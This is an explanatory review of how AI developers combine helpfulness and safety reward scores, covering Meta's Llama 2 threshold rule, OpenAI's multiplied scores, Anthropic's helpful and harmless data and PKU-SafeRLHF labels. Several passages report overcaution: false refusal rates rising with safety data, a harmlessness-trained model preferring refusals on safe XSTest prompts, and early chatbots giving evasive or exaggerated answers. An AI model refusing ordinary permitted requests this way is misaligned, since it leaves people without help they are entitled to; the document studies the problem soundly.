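Reinforcement learning needs one score per response. Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe responses, and it used the tag to decide which model's score to use. If S is the safety score and H the helpfulness score, the combined score R is

R = S, if the prompt has a safety tag or S is below 0.15

R = H, otherwise

Meta then transformed R to make training more stable, but this doesn't change the order of the answers. It also subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

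If the roast prompt has a safety tag, only the safety scores count, so the 50% answer ranks first with a score of 0.94 and the two sets of insulting jokes come last.

Without the tag in the prompt, the 1% answer still gets its safety score of 0.05, because that is below the threshold. The other four get their helpfulness scores. The 10% answer, a list of insults, moves from fourth place to first with 0.66, and the 50% answer, a refusal, drops from first to third with 0.41.

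In the earlier dog-training example, safety could have any weight w between 0 and 1. Meta's rule sets w to 1 if the prompt has a tag or the response's safety score falls below the threshold, and to 0 otherwise. ArmoRM's gate also sets its weights according to the prompt, but they can fall between 0 and 1.

A small difference in safety scores can cause a large difference in combined scores when two answers fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The 1% and 10% answers are similar lists of jokes with almost identical helpfulness scores, but without the tag their combined scores are 0.05 and 0.66. The 10% answer clears the threshold by only 0.03. If Meta had set the threshold at 0.2, that answer would have scored 0.18, and the 25% answer would have won with 0.48.

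Meta chose 0.15 after checking the rule on its safety test set. Of the responses that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe, so the threshold rarely penalized a safe response, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. The Ponzi answer, at 0.21, would pass and receive its helpfulness score of 0.98 if its prompt had no tag. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses but presumably flag more safe ones too. At 0.5, the safety model identified 90.4% of unsafe responses, after Meta had added a training term for telling safe from unsafe text. The tag reduces the danger of a low threshold, because an unsafe response to a tagged prompt can't receive its helpfulness score.

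A mistaken tag can do harm in the other direction. Meta also asked its six versions what a dessert called "sex in a pan" tastes like, using only the dessert's name. The version trained on all the safety data treated it as a sexual activity and warned against it. That answer had the highest safety score of the six (0.92) and the lowest helpfulness score (0.07). If someone had tagged the prompt because of the word "sex", the worst answer would have won. Without the tag, two answers that treat it as food would have tied for first at 0.18, even though both describe the wrong dish.

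Meta also measured how often these versions refused harmless requests. On 210 prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the false refusal rate rose from 15% to 27% as the safety data increased. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate never exceeded about 0.05%. The average helpfulness score barely changed, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

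For its final comparison with other chatbots, Meta asked human evaluators a single question about which response was better, defined as "helpful while also being safe and honest." The question gave no weights for these qualities, so evaluators had to decide how to balance them, although Meta had kept them separate during training.

### What developers have done since

Meta changed parts of this approach for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a reward model "covering different capabilities", which Meta trained on preference data after removing pairs with similar responses. Meta also dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew.

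Meta was still using separate scorers for helpfulness and safety in 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with both, plus a third reward model that predicted whether a user would react to a response with a heart emoji. The heart model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, since users rarely respond positively to them. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety model to counteract the bias.

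Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts, so the type of prompt determined which score a response received, much as the tag had in 2023. They fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety and varied the weight on hearts. In a test with real users, a heart weight of 0.1 increased heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. But the average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety scores fell as well. The researchers could see these declines because the three scores were separate.

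Other developers have separated helpfulness from safety in different ways. Researchers at Peking University trained for helpfulness while setting a limit on harm. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses one reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. That reward model is trained partly on examples with a score for each quality.

OpenAI multiplied helpfulness and safety scores when it trained GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) scored responses to safety-related prompts from 0 to 1 on each and used the product as the reward. A seriously unsafe response gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. If a response is perfectly safe, the reward equals its helpfulness score. Between these extremes, the reward falls gradually as safety falls, without the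 sudden drop at Meta's threshold.

OpenAI also broadened what counts as helpful. A response can score well by fulfilling the request directly, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training focused on refusals, keeping the rest of the setup the same. The new approach made responses safer on prompts that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, kept safety similar on openly malicious ones, and made the safe responses more helpful. Since the reward rule and the training examples changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

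Multiplying Meta's scores for the five roast answers gives 0.03, 0.12, 0.44, 0.39 and 0.35, in the order of the table. The 25% answer, which refuses the insults but still provides some jokes, now wins. Under Meta's rule, the 50% answer won with the tag and the 10% answer won without it, so three ways of combining the same scores produce three different winners. The 25% answer might not win with OpenAI's own scorers, because if OpenAI's safety policy allowed insulting jokes at a comedy roast, all five answers could score 1 for safety and the most helpful one would win.

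## Reward models trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Meta's two reward models shared some training data, which helps explain why they ranked most clear-cut safety pairs the same way. Anthropic published its helpfulness and harmlessness labels as separate sets, so researchers can train a reward model on either one alone. A model trained on the helpfulness set and one trained on the harmlessness set rank most pairs in several standard tests in opposite order. It is harder to tell how much of this difference comes from the rubric, because the two sets contain very different conversations.

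### How Anthropic collected the two sets

In both of Anthropic's tasks, the conversation continued from the reply the crowdworker picked. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for help or advice and picked the better reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as toxic language or help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The dataset stores the more harmful reply as "rejected" and the other as "chosen".

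Bai and colleagues asked workers to choose the more harmful reply so that the workers could fully exploit a model's weaknesses, which suited the team's other research on harmful behavior. Early versions of the task had asked for the least harmful reply, but some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding its absence, and they made labeling errors.

Each conversation continued from the response the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to get better as they went on and harmlessness conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to see this as a flaw, because a model could learn from their data what to avoid but would see almost no sophisticated answers to harmful requests after the first turn. They wanted a model that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

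The helpfulness set has about 118,000 comparisons and the harmlessness set has about 44,000. Anthropic's earliest model wrote the replies in nearly all of the harmlessness comparisons, but later, better models wrote them in more than 60% of the helpfulness comparisons.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, assessed the "chosen" replies in a random sample of about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness set. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. In 44.5%, the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. In the remaining 43.7%, the chosen reply was harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse. Only one person judged each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the labels used to train a reward model on this data still mark far more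 failed replies than good refusals as preferred.

### What Anthropic found

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data couldn't explain the differences. Models trained on only one set scored "significantly worse than chance" on the other. Noise alone wouldn't push scores below chance, so these models must have learned preferences that were partly reversed on the other set.

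Models trained on both sets did much better, and the larger ones were less sensitive to the mixture. In another test, Bai and colleagues made the harmlessness labels count ten times as much in training. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a mixed model may first classify the request and then score the reply accordingly, which larger models can do more reliably. That would be a trade-off rule like ArmoRM's gate, except that the model would have to learn it from the labels without a separate component.

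The tension also affected the chatbots that Anthropic trained with these scores. Early versions gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame an imbalance in training. A model can get a high harmlessness score by recognizing a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that", whereas a helpful answer takes more skill. The chatbot's harmlessness scores were already at the top of the range in the labeled data, while its helpfulness scores could still rise. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

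Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) put more of the blame on the labels, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. For new comparisons, Anthropic told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies. Chatbots trained only for helpfulness and those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness then received much closer harmlessness ratings. The new instructions probably contributed, but Anthropic had also switched to workers from a different company.

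*Constitutional AI* also directly compares scorers on the same responses. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit harm, then repeatedly criticized and rewrote its answers to make them less harmful. With each revision, the average score rose from a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on harmlessness labels and fell from one trained on helpfulness labels. The average score from a third model, trained on both, also rose. Since all three scored the same text, differences between test prompts can't explain the opposite trends, although the models had learned from different conversations.

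### Fifty-four reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, repeated the comparison with public benchmarks and much smaller models. They used three language models from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each separately on the helpfulness set, the harmlessness set and both together, using three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 54 reward models. Models trained on one set picked the right response in about 69% to 75% of held-out pairs from that set, so neither kind was unusually bad at its own task.

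The researchers then tested all 54 on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight safety tasks from RewardBench and two similar benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy on some of the tasks with two responses.

| Test | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, hard pairs | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
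| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | 61.4% | 44.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar, adversarial "neighbor" pairs | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

Each of AlpacaEval's hard pairs sets an answer from Tulu 2, a large open chatbot, against one from an older OpenAI model, and the Tulu answer is the labeled winner. The helpful model picked the winner 95.6% of the time and the harmless model 15.9%, so they must have picked different answers on at least 79% of the pairs. For every architecture, the helpful version scored above 90% and the harmless version scored between 8% and 25%. On the dangerous requests, the helpful and harmless models picked different answers on at least 95% of pairs.

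XSTest shows more clearly what each model had learned, because it includes both unsafe prompts and safe ones that only sound alarming and should be answered. The harmless model preferred the refusal on 98.7% of the unsafe prompts and 94.2% of the safe ones, so it was right on only 5.8% of the safe prompts. The helpful model preferred the refusal on 11.5% of the unsafe prompts and 8.6% of the safe ones. Both models barely distinguished between the two kinds of prompt.

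The mixed model did distinguish between safe and unsafe prompts, preferring the refusal 86.1% of the time on unsafe prompts and 36.1% on safe ones. If the two groups count equally, its accuracy is 75%, compared with 51% for the helpful model and 52% for the harmless one. Tanwar and Atanasova emphasize that mixed models often do worse than specialized ones, and on many individual tests they do. But at least five of the eight safety tests always count the refusal as correct, so a model that prefers refusals almost every time gets a high average. The mixed model is clearly the best of the three at judging when to refuse, which takes both kinds of data.

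### Where the harmless model beats the helpful one

The harmless model also did better on several tests of helpfulness. LLMBar includes four sets of adversarial pairs, in which the worse response may look good but doesn't do what the user asked. The harmless model picked the better response in 64% to 74% of these pairs, and the helpful model in 21% to 41%. The harmless model also scored higher on tests of staying on topic, factual accuracy and following precise instructions, though by just 3 points on the last.

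Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to misleading answers. Anthropic's instructions to its workers partly support this. At one stage, Anthropic encouraged its regular workers to ask nonsensical questions, such as why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, and to treat confident but inaccurate answers as harmful. Some of the harmlessness labels may therefore favor accurate answers.

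However, the harmless model might simply give lower scores to answers that look helpful. That would help on adversarial pairs, where the attractive answer is the wrong one, but seriously hurt on ordinary pairs, where the better answer usually looks better too. The results fit this pattern. The model scored 74.3% on the adversarial neighbor pairs, but only 15.9% on AlpacaEval's hard pairs and below chance on LLMBar's natural pairs, which were not designed to mislead. Chehbouni and colleagues found that nearly half of the "chosen" replies in its training data were failures, so a preference for poor answers would not be surprising.

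Comparing the models on adversarial and ordinary pairs in which both responses are equally long and polished would help separate these explanations. A robust scorer should do well on both kinds of pairs, while the accuracy of one that had only learned to avoid attractive answers should fall toward 50%.

### Retention

To measure how much a mixed model keeps of what the specialized models can do, Tanwar and Atanasova defined retention. They took all the items that the helpful model, the harmless model or both got right, and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right:

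retention = (items right for the mixed model and at least one specialized model) / (items right for at least one specialized model)

Suppose that for 80 of 100 pairs, at least one specialized model is right, and the mixed model is right on 48 of those 80. Retention is then 0.6. Retention averaged 0.62 on safety tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks, but it varied widely by task. It was 0.96 on AlpacaEval's hard pairs, 0.87 on offensive requests that a model should refuse, and only 0.24 on the adversarial neighbor pairs. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as a sign that mixed training preserves simple behavior but loses subtler skills.

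Retention is a strict measure when the specialized models disagree. If they rank every pair in opposite order, one of them is always right, even if neither has any skill, so the mixed model's retention equals its accuracy. XSTest's safe prompts come close to this case, with retention of 0.68 and accuracy of 64%. On the adversarial neighbor pairs, the mixed model mostly behaved like the helpful one, so it missed the many pairs that only the harmless model had ranked correctly. This is a loss of skill only if the harmless model had skill on those pairs.

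Random variation also lowers retention. Two helpful models trained with different seeds would not get exactly the same items right, so their overlap would be a better benchmark than a score of 1. Choosing at random between two responses would average 0.5.

On held-out pairs from Anthropic's own data, the smallest SmolLM2 model was about 6 points less accurate when trained and tested on both sets than when trained and tested on either one. The gap was about 4 points for the medium model and only about 1 point for the largest. Even when mixed models picked the right response, their scores tended to be closer to zero, with smaller gaps between good and bad responses. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had similarly found that their mixed models were slightly underconfident. The penalty for mixing the data therefore seems real but shrinks quickly with model size, at least within this family.

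### The neurons behind the scores

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the models. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, called its activation. They fed each specialized model the data it had been trained on, ranked its neurons by average activation and selected the top 10%, most of which were in the later layers. They then ablated these neurons, setting their activations to zero, to see which verdicts changed.

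In the harmless model, ablation reduced accuracy on safety tests by 12 points on average and slightly increased it on helpfulness tests. In the helpful model, it reduced accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and increased it on safety tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the neurons support one objective and inhibit the other.

Most of these averages have a simpler explanation. Damage that makes a scorer more random moves its accuracy toward 50%, whether it started above or below. On XSTest, ablation lowered the harmless model's accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% on unsafe prompts and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% on safe ones. The helpful model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 74.0% on AlpacaEval's hard pairs and rose from 22.8% to 34.7% on one set of adversarial LLMBar pairs. All four accuracies moved toward 50% without crossing it. The scores also shrank toward zero,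 as we would expect if ablation had reduced the models' confidence in general.

In one architecture, GPT-2 medium, ablation reversed which prompts the harmless version mostly got right. Its accuracy rose from 6.0% to 70.9% on XSTest's safe prompts and fell from 99.6% to 39.4% on the unsafe ones. Added randomness can't produce this reversal. In the harmless version of GPT-2 large, however, ablation changed average accuracy on the safety tests by just 0.2 points. The neurons clearly matter in most of the models, but the evidence that they actively suppress the other objective is uneven.

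In the mixed model, about half of the neurons on either the helpful or the harmless list were on both. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by only 30%. Ablating the shared neurons cut the model's accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons found on only one list never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. An overlap of one half makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the other groups, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap in accuracy loss.

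Shared neurons could serve the same function for both objectives, such as recognizing what a prompt is about. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful model into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy on each test rose or fell, then repeated this with activations from the harmless model. They scored a test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

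The average on safety tests was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. Seven of the eight safety tests had negative scores and the eighth was zero. So the same neurons could push the mixed model's safety verdicts either way, depending on which specialized model supplied the activations. This is the study's best evidence that the two objectives compete for the same parts of a model. The evidence doesn't extend to helpfulness tests, where the average was −0.04 and some scores were positive and others negative.

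### Prompts as well as rubrics

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the rubric, because Anthropic's workers never judged the same pairs of responses under both rubrics. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the conversations by topic, the two sets shared only one, the interaction between worker and assistant. People in the helpfulness set talked about cooking, history and holidays, while those in the harmlessness set talked about digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. A reward model could learn to prefer cautious replies because of the standard the workers applied, the subjects they raised or the replies they had to choose from.

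A model's preferences can differ greatly from its labelers' rubric. Anthropic's detailed guide for the helpfulness task told workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A model that had fully learned this rubric would often prefer responses that refuse dangerous requests, but Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful model did so only 0.2% of the time. This is probably because people asking for recipes rarely make dangerous requests, so the labels contained few examples where that part of the rubric applied.

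Chehbouni and colleagues also found that the choice of prompts affects refusals. They used direct preference optimization to train three older language models on the helpfulness set alone and on both sets. Adding the harmlessness data raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from below 2% to between 44% and 63%, but also raised refusals of safe ones from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. The figures count replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they include some where the model failed to understand the question rather than refused it.

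The researchers then removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", and retrained the models. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% in one model and from 26% to 21% in another, and barely changed in the third. The remaining labels reflected the same rubric, so the improvement came from changing the prompts, or possibly from having less data. Before the filtering, one model had refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans but only 20% of those about older people, although no one had asked labelers to treat these groups differently.

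Some evidence suggests that prompts aren't the whole explanation. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained separate reward models on five sets of labels, including Anthropic's two and others for summaries, web-based answers and general assistant conversations, and compared how the models scored harmlessness pairs. Relative to an untrained model, the harmless model's scores shifted in one direction and the other four models' scores shifted in another. Those four had trained on very different prompts, so a difference in prompts alone doesn't make two models' scores shift in different directions. But none of the four had trained on conversations designed to provoke harm, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the rubric from that of the prompts.

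The models' small size is another reason for caution. Tanwar and Atanasova's largest has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest in 2022, and Bai and colleagues had already found that the tension weakened as models grew. The largest mixed SmolLM2 model was right on 98% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 68% of its safe ones, compared with 99.8% and 4% for its harmless counterpart. In *RewardBench*, Lambert and colleagues found that some public reward models favored complying with every request, but the top models handled both kinds of prompt well.

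The opposite verdicts are therefore solid evidence about models trained on one set or the other, but they don't show how often two rubrics would disagree on the same pair. Measuring that requires annotators to judge each pair by both standards, which researchers at Peking University had them do.

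## The Peking University datasets: two questions about the same pair

Researchers at Peking University asked annotators to rank the same responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They did this for BeaverTails (a 2023 dataset), Safe RLHF (a 2023 training method), and PKU-SafeRLHF (a 2024 follow-up dataset). Because both rankings cover the same prompt and responses, a difference between them can't come from the conversations, whereas with Anthropic's two datasets it could.

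### How annotators ranked the responses

The first dataset, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), took questions from earlier collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, including one from Anthropic. Alpaca-7B, which often answered such questions, wrote several different responses to each.

Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They judged the question and response together, so a response that defused a dangerous question counted as safe. ArmoRM's safety head was trained on these labels. Annotators then saw a prompt with several responses, each showing its safety label, and gave two separate rankings.

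For the helpfulness ranking, the guidelines required annotators to ignore safety, correctness, law and morality and consider only whether a response gave users what they wanted. If a user asked for help planning a crime, the more detailed and practical plan counted as more helpful. For the harmlessness ranking, annotators had to place every safe response above every unsafe one. They also had to rank safe responses that offered advice or legal guidance above bare refusals.

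At first, annotators did everything in one pass. They disagreed with the researchers so much about what counted as harmless that a large part of the ranking data was unusable. Asking about the 14 categories in a separate first pass raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. The larger version of BeaverTails has about 362,000 comparisons under each rubric.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure to train a chatbot in *Safe RLHF*. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first wins on helpfulness and the second on harmlessness. The dataset keeps both verdicts, so the annotator never has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

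In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) expanded the list to 19 categories, added three severity levels and had GPT-4 suggest labels for annotators to review. They also changed the helpfulness guidelines to put accuracy first and allow credit for refusals that included an explanation. In one pair, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A explains how, while response B warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The label favors B on both helpfulness and harmlessness, although A should have been more helpful under the 2023 guidelines. Some of the newer helpfulness labels may therefore include concern for safety.

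### What the agreement rates show

In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons. Dai and colleagues then used the conventional method of asking for a single overall verdict on responses from the first round of training, and agreement was 61.7%. They also inspected a tenth of the labels, and the share they approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%.

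One explanation is that annotators see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. Suppose half of them decide conflict pairs by helpfulness and half by safety, and that two people applying the same criterion agree 68% of the time. Two random annotators would use the same criterion on a conflict pair half the time and opposite criteria half the time, so they would agree on (68% + 32%)/2, or 50%, of these pairs. If conflict pairs made up 35% of the data and agreement on the rest were 68%, overall agreement would be 61.7%, the figure Dai and colleagues found. That is a large share of conflict pairs, but not an absurd one for a dataset full of dangerous requests.

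If this is right, some of the apparent noise in overall labels is disagreement about values. But agreement could fall even if everyone used the same weights. In the dog-training example, equal weights left the two responses only half a point apart, so small errors could easily change the verdict. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask annotators for their overall verdicts again a few days later. People with different but stable weights would repeat their answers, while people making close calls would often change them.

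BeaverTails gives reason for caution about the size of the effect. Its annotators also answered separate questions, but they agreed on only 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as for the overall verdict in Safe RLHF. The comparison within Safe RLHF is better controlled, because the researchers tried to change only the question. But the same research group used the same basic design for both datasets and got agreement rates that differed by 6 or 7 points, so details of training and quality control may matter as much as separating the questions.

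In PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions, which probably made their answers more alike.

### How often the two labels conflict

None of the three papers reports how often the more helpful response in a pair is not the safer one. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and found no significant correlation between its scores and whether a response was safe. If that also holds among responses to the same prompt, then in pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the unsafe one should be more helpful about half the time. This is only a rough guess, because their comparison pooled responses to different prompts.

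Both labels are public, so anyone can count how often they differ, but the count would include annotation errors as well as real conflicts. Suppose the more helpful response were always the safer one, and annotators made independent errors at the rates implied by Safe RLHF's agreement figures, about 19% for helpfulness and 21% for safety. The two labels would still differ on about 32% of pairs, so a raw count of 35% could mean that real conflicts were rare. If the same person gives both labels, the errors may coincide more often, which would lower this baseline. Several independent labels for each pair would make it possible to estimate how often real conflicts occur.

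The helpfulness and safety labels can also conflict when neither response refuses. In another PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to hack into a government database, and both responses recommend deceptive emails. Annotators marked both as unsafe and severely harmful, but labeled response A more helpful and response B safer.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators also gave overall labels to the same pairs that have separate helpfulness and safety labels. Comparing these labels would show which quality people favor when the two conflict, but Ji and colleagues don't report the result. The training experiments provide only indirect, mixed evidence.

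When Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot on overall verdicts, it became noticeably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels. This could be because annotators often favored helpfulness in conflict pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, however, models trained on overall labels beat their starting versions on harmlessness in 86% to 89% of comparisons, and on helpfulness in 81% to 84%. Models trained on separate labels did better, at 87% to 94% for harmlessness and 87% to 88% for helpfulness. Overall labels therefore don't always reward harmful responses, but these results can't show how annotators decided individual conflict pairs. The training methods also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

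### How training combines the two labels

Keeping two labels postpones the trade-off, but a chatbot still has to give one response. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" on the harmlessness labels. A higher cost means a more harmful response.

Since an ordinary Bradley-Terry score has no meaningful zero, the cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, with a training term that pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. If a response has cost C, the predicted probability that an annotator would call it unsafe is

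P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−C)

A cost of 0 means a 50% predicted chance that the response is unsafe, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. This scale lets the model identify pairs in which both responses are unsafe, which it couldn't learn to do from rankings alone.

The chatbot's training then has a goal and a limit:

maximize average reward, subject to average cost ≤ L

Dai and colleagues first described a goal of keeping the cost of every response at zero or less. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Nine responses with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 have an average cost of −0.7, which satisfies a limit of 0 despite the one very harmful response. Llama 2's threshold applied to each response separately.

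To enforce the limit, training uses a multiplier, λ (lambda), which sets the price of harm. Apart from the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the chatbot is trained to maximize

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

This is a weighted average of helpfulness and safety in which the weight on safety is w = λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, the two count equally. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the average cost is below it. The size of each change depends on λ, how far the average cost is from the limit, and a learning rate. With λ at 1 and the learning rate of 0.04 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to about 1.08 in one update.

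This may look as though training finds the right balance automatically, but someone has to choose the limit. Suppose a chatbot can answer a prompt in only two ways:

| Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, more helpful | 4 | 2 |
| B, safer | 1 | −4 |

If the chatbot gives A with probability p, its average cost is 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4. A limit of 0 allows A up to two-thirds of the time, and a limit of −3 allows it up to one-sixth of the time. Lowering the limit from 0 to −3 reduces the average reward from 3 to 1.5, although the responses, their scores and the labels behind them are unchanged. The limit is therefore a trade-off rule, like w in the earlier example. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

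The example also suggests why an adjustable multiplier might work better than a fixed one. At λ = 0.5, A and B have the same total. With a fixed λ below 0.5, the chatbot would do best by always giving A, and above 0.5 by always giving B. An adjustable λ can move up and down to keep the average cost near the limit. Real training is less abrupt, partly because of the drift penalty, but Dai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4.

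After three rounds, annotators marked 2.5% of responses to the researchers' test prompts as harmful, down from 53.1%. Human evaluators also preferred the final chatbot to the original for helpfulness. The researchers had added new prompts between rounds that exposed the chatbot's weaknesses, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

### Why "safer" does not mean "safe"

A harmlessness label compares two responses, so the preferred one can still be unsafe, or the rejected one safe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how often this happens in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They had GPT-4o-mini classify each response as safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. In 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the "chosen" responses were unsafe. In 49,388 pairs from Anthropic's dataset,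 87.2% of the "rejected" responses were safe.

Kumar and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are "effectively inverted". They filtered both datasets to keep only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, and 16.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs passed. The rejected response was unsafe in 97.9% of all pairs, so both responses must have been unsafe in 81.9% (97.9% minus 16.0%). The same arithmetic gives a full breakdown of each dataset, assuming that the filter removed nothing else.

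| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains inverted labels. When exactly one response in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair was safe, it was the chosen one about 98% of the time. The most common problem was that neither response was safe. In Anthropic's data, both responses were usually safe, so the label had to reflect something other than whether a response was safe.

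That is what we would expect from Anthropic's helpfulness set, where people mostly asked for ordinary advice. Kumar and colleagues describe their sample only as single-turn conversations and don't say how many came from that set and how many from the harmlessness set. The split matters because "rejected" means less helpful in the helpfulness set and more harmful in the harmlessness set. In one of their examples, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The rejected reply refuses, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?"

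They don't identify the PKU-SafeRLHF subset either, and GPT-4o-mini marked a surprisingly high 90% of its chosen and rejected responses unsafe. Human annotators had marked 55% of BeaverTails responses unsafe, and the accuracy figures for moderation tools in PKU-SafeRLHF imply that about half the responses in its test data were unsafe. The 2026 sample may have contained unusually harmful pairs, or GPT-4o-mini may have applied a stricter standard than the annotators.

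Kumar and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against human judgments on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the model had called an unsafe response safe, so it didn't seem too strict. But those responses came from chatbots answering benchmark prompts, and the result might not hold for the two datasets.

Even if the true share is well below 82%, it matters for developers who use only the chosen and rejected responses. Direct preference optimization would teach a chatbot to favor the less harmful of two bad answers without indicating that it should give neither. PKU-SafeRLHF includes a safe or unsafe label for each response, so developers can filter the pairs or train a cost model in which zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

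### Recent uses of separate labels

Kumar and colleagues combined the 10,931 pairs that passed their filter into a new dataset and used it to compare ways of ordering training examples from easy to hard. All the methods in their main comparison used the filtered data, so the results don't show how much the filtering itself helped.

Kumar and colleagues also built a larger training set from BeaverTails by pairing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, without needing the original rankings. Models trained on this set favored the safe response in about 63% of held-out pairs, compared with about 89% for the filtered dataset. They suspect that the BeaverTails labels are noisier. A single AI judge's labels may also be easier to predict than those of many annotators, whether or not the judge is right.

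Other researchers keep the two scores separate during training and treat conflicts between them as a technical problem. In *GD2PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a chatbot write several responses to a prompt, then compare each with the group's average on helpfulness and on safety. The strict version of their method ignores any response that is above average on one and below average on the other. A softer version discards a response only if the two relative scores mostly cancel out. With equal weights, +1 for helpfulness and −0.8 for safety add up to 0.2, which is 11% of the 1.8 they would total if both were positive. For +1 and −0.1, the figure is 82%.

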